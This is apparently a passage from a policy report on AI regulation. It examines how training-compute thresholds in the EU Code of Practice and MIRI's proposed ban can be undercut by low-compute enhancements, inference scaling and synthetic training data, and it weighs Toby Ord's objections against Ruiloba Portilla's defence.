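In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk management standards. The Code calls for elicitation that matches what likely misusers could achieve, and for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements. Developers choose the size of the margin. This approach is close to version 2 of Anthropic's policy, except that a regulator can question the developer's reasoning.

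### Rules triggered by training compute

Some rules apply to a model because of the compute used to train it, whatever its test scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training begins, and it does not depend on how well anyone elicits the model's abilities.

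Enhancements that take little compute weaken the link between training compute and what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, proposes an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, and add an enhancement with a gain of 20. On tasks that suit the enhancement, the model would perform like an unenhanced model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the limit.

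MIRI's proposal would also ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and require training runs above 10²² FLOP to be declared and approved. Even these limits would miss most of the techniques in the 2023 survey. Fine-tuning that takes 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run uses 10²² FLOP, which only just reaches the declaration threshold. Most of the surveyed techniques that involve fine-tuning need less than that, and prompts and scaffolds need no training.

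Toby Ord has raised two objections to compute thresholds, both based on models thinking for longer. A developer could keep training compute low and use a lot of compute at inference, which in the extreme could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Or it could have a model think at length to produce excellent training data, train a better model of similar size on that data, and repeat.

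Ruiloba Portilla defends thresholds against the first objection. Besides the plateau in scores at high token counts, he found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Extra tokens are also an inefficient substitute for training compute. If the 14-fold increase in tokens from his GPQA Diamond example held for every tenfold cut in training compute, offsetting a 1,000-fold cut would take 14³, or about 2,700, times as many tokens, and scores would probably level off before then.

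This defence is fairly convincing for a single long attempt. But Ruiloba Portilla did not study making repeated attempts and filtering for the best answer, the method that gave AlphaCode a gain of more than 100. His benchmarks are mainly science and other tasks with checkable answers, and his training-compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

He finds the second objection harder to dismiss. Model size relative to the compute-optimal size for the training budget has been falling by about 42% a year, which makes models cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI capabilities has fallen about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging his data give very different rates. Developers can therefore produce good training data much more cheaply. He cannot tell from public data whether any company is already using the full cycle, but he thinks the conditions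 for it are in place.

Regulators could lower a threshold to allow for enhancements, much as a developer acts before a model reaches a dangerous test score. They would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²³ FLOP to cover every model that could match an unenhanced 10²⁵ FLOP model after an enhancement with a gain of 20. They would also have to keep lowering it as training methods improve, and each reduction would cover more developers whose models pose little danger.

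That drawback is easier to accept if crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to test its model than if it bans the training run. A threshold that triggers testing can be set low enough to allow for large gains, and the tests can then separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Their accuracy still depends on how well the testers elicit each model's abilities. Ruiloba Portilla supports keeping thresholds but adjusting them as the effects of inference become clearer.
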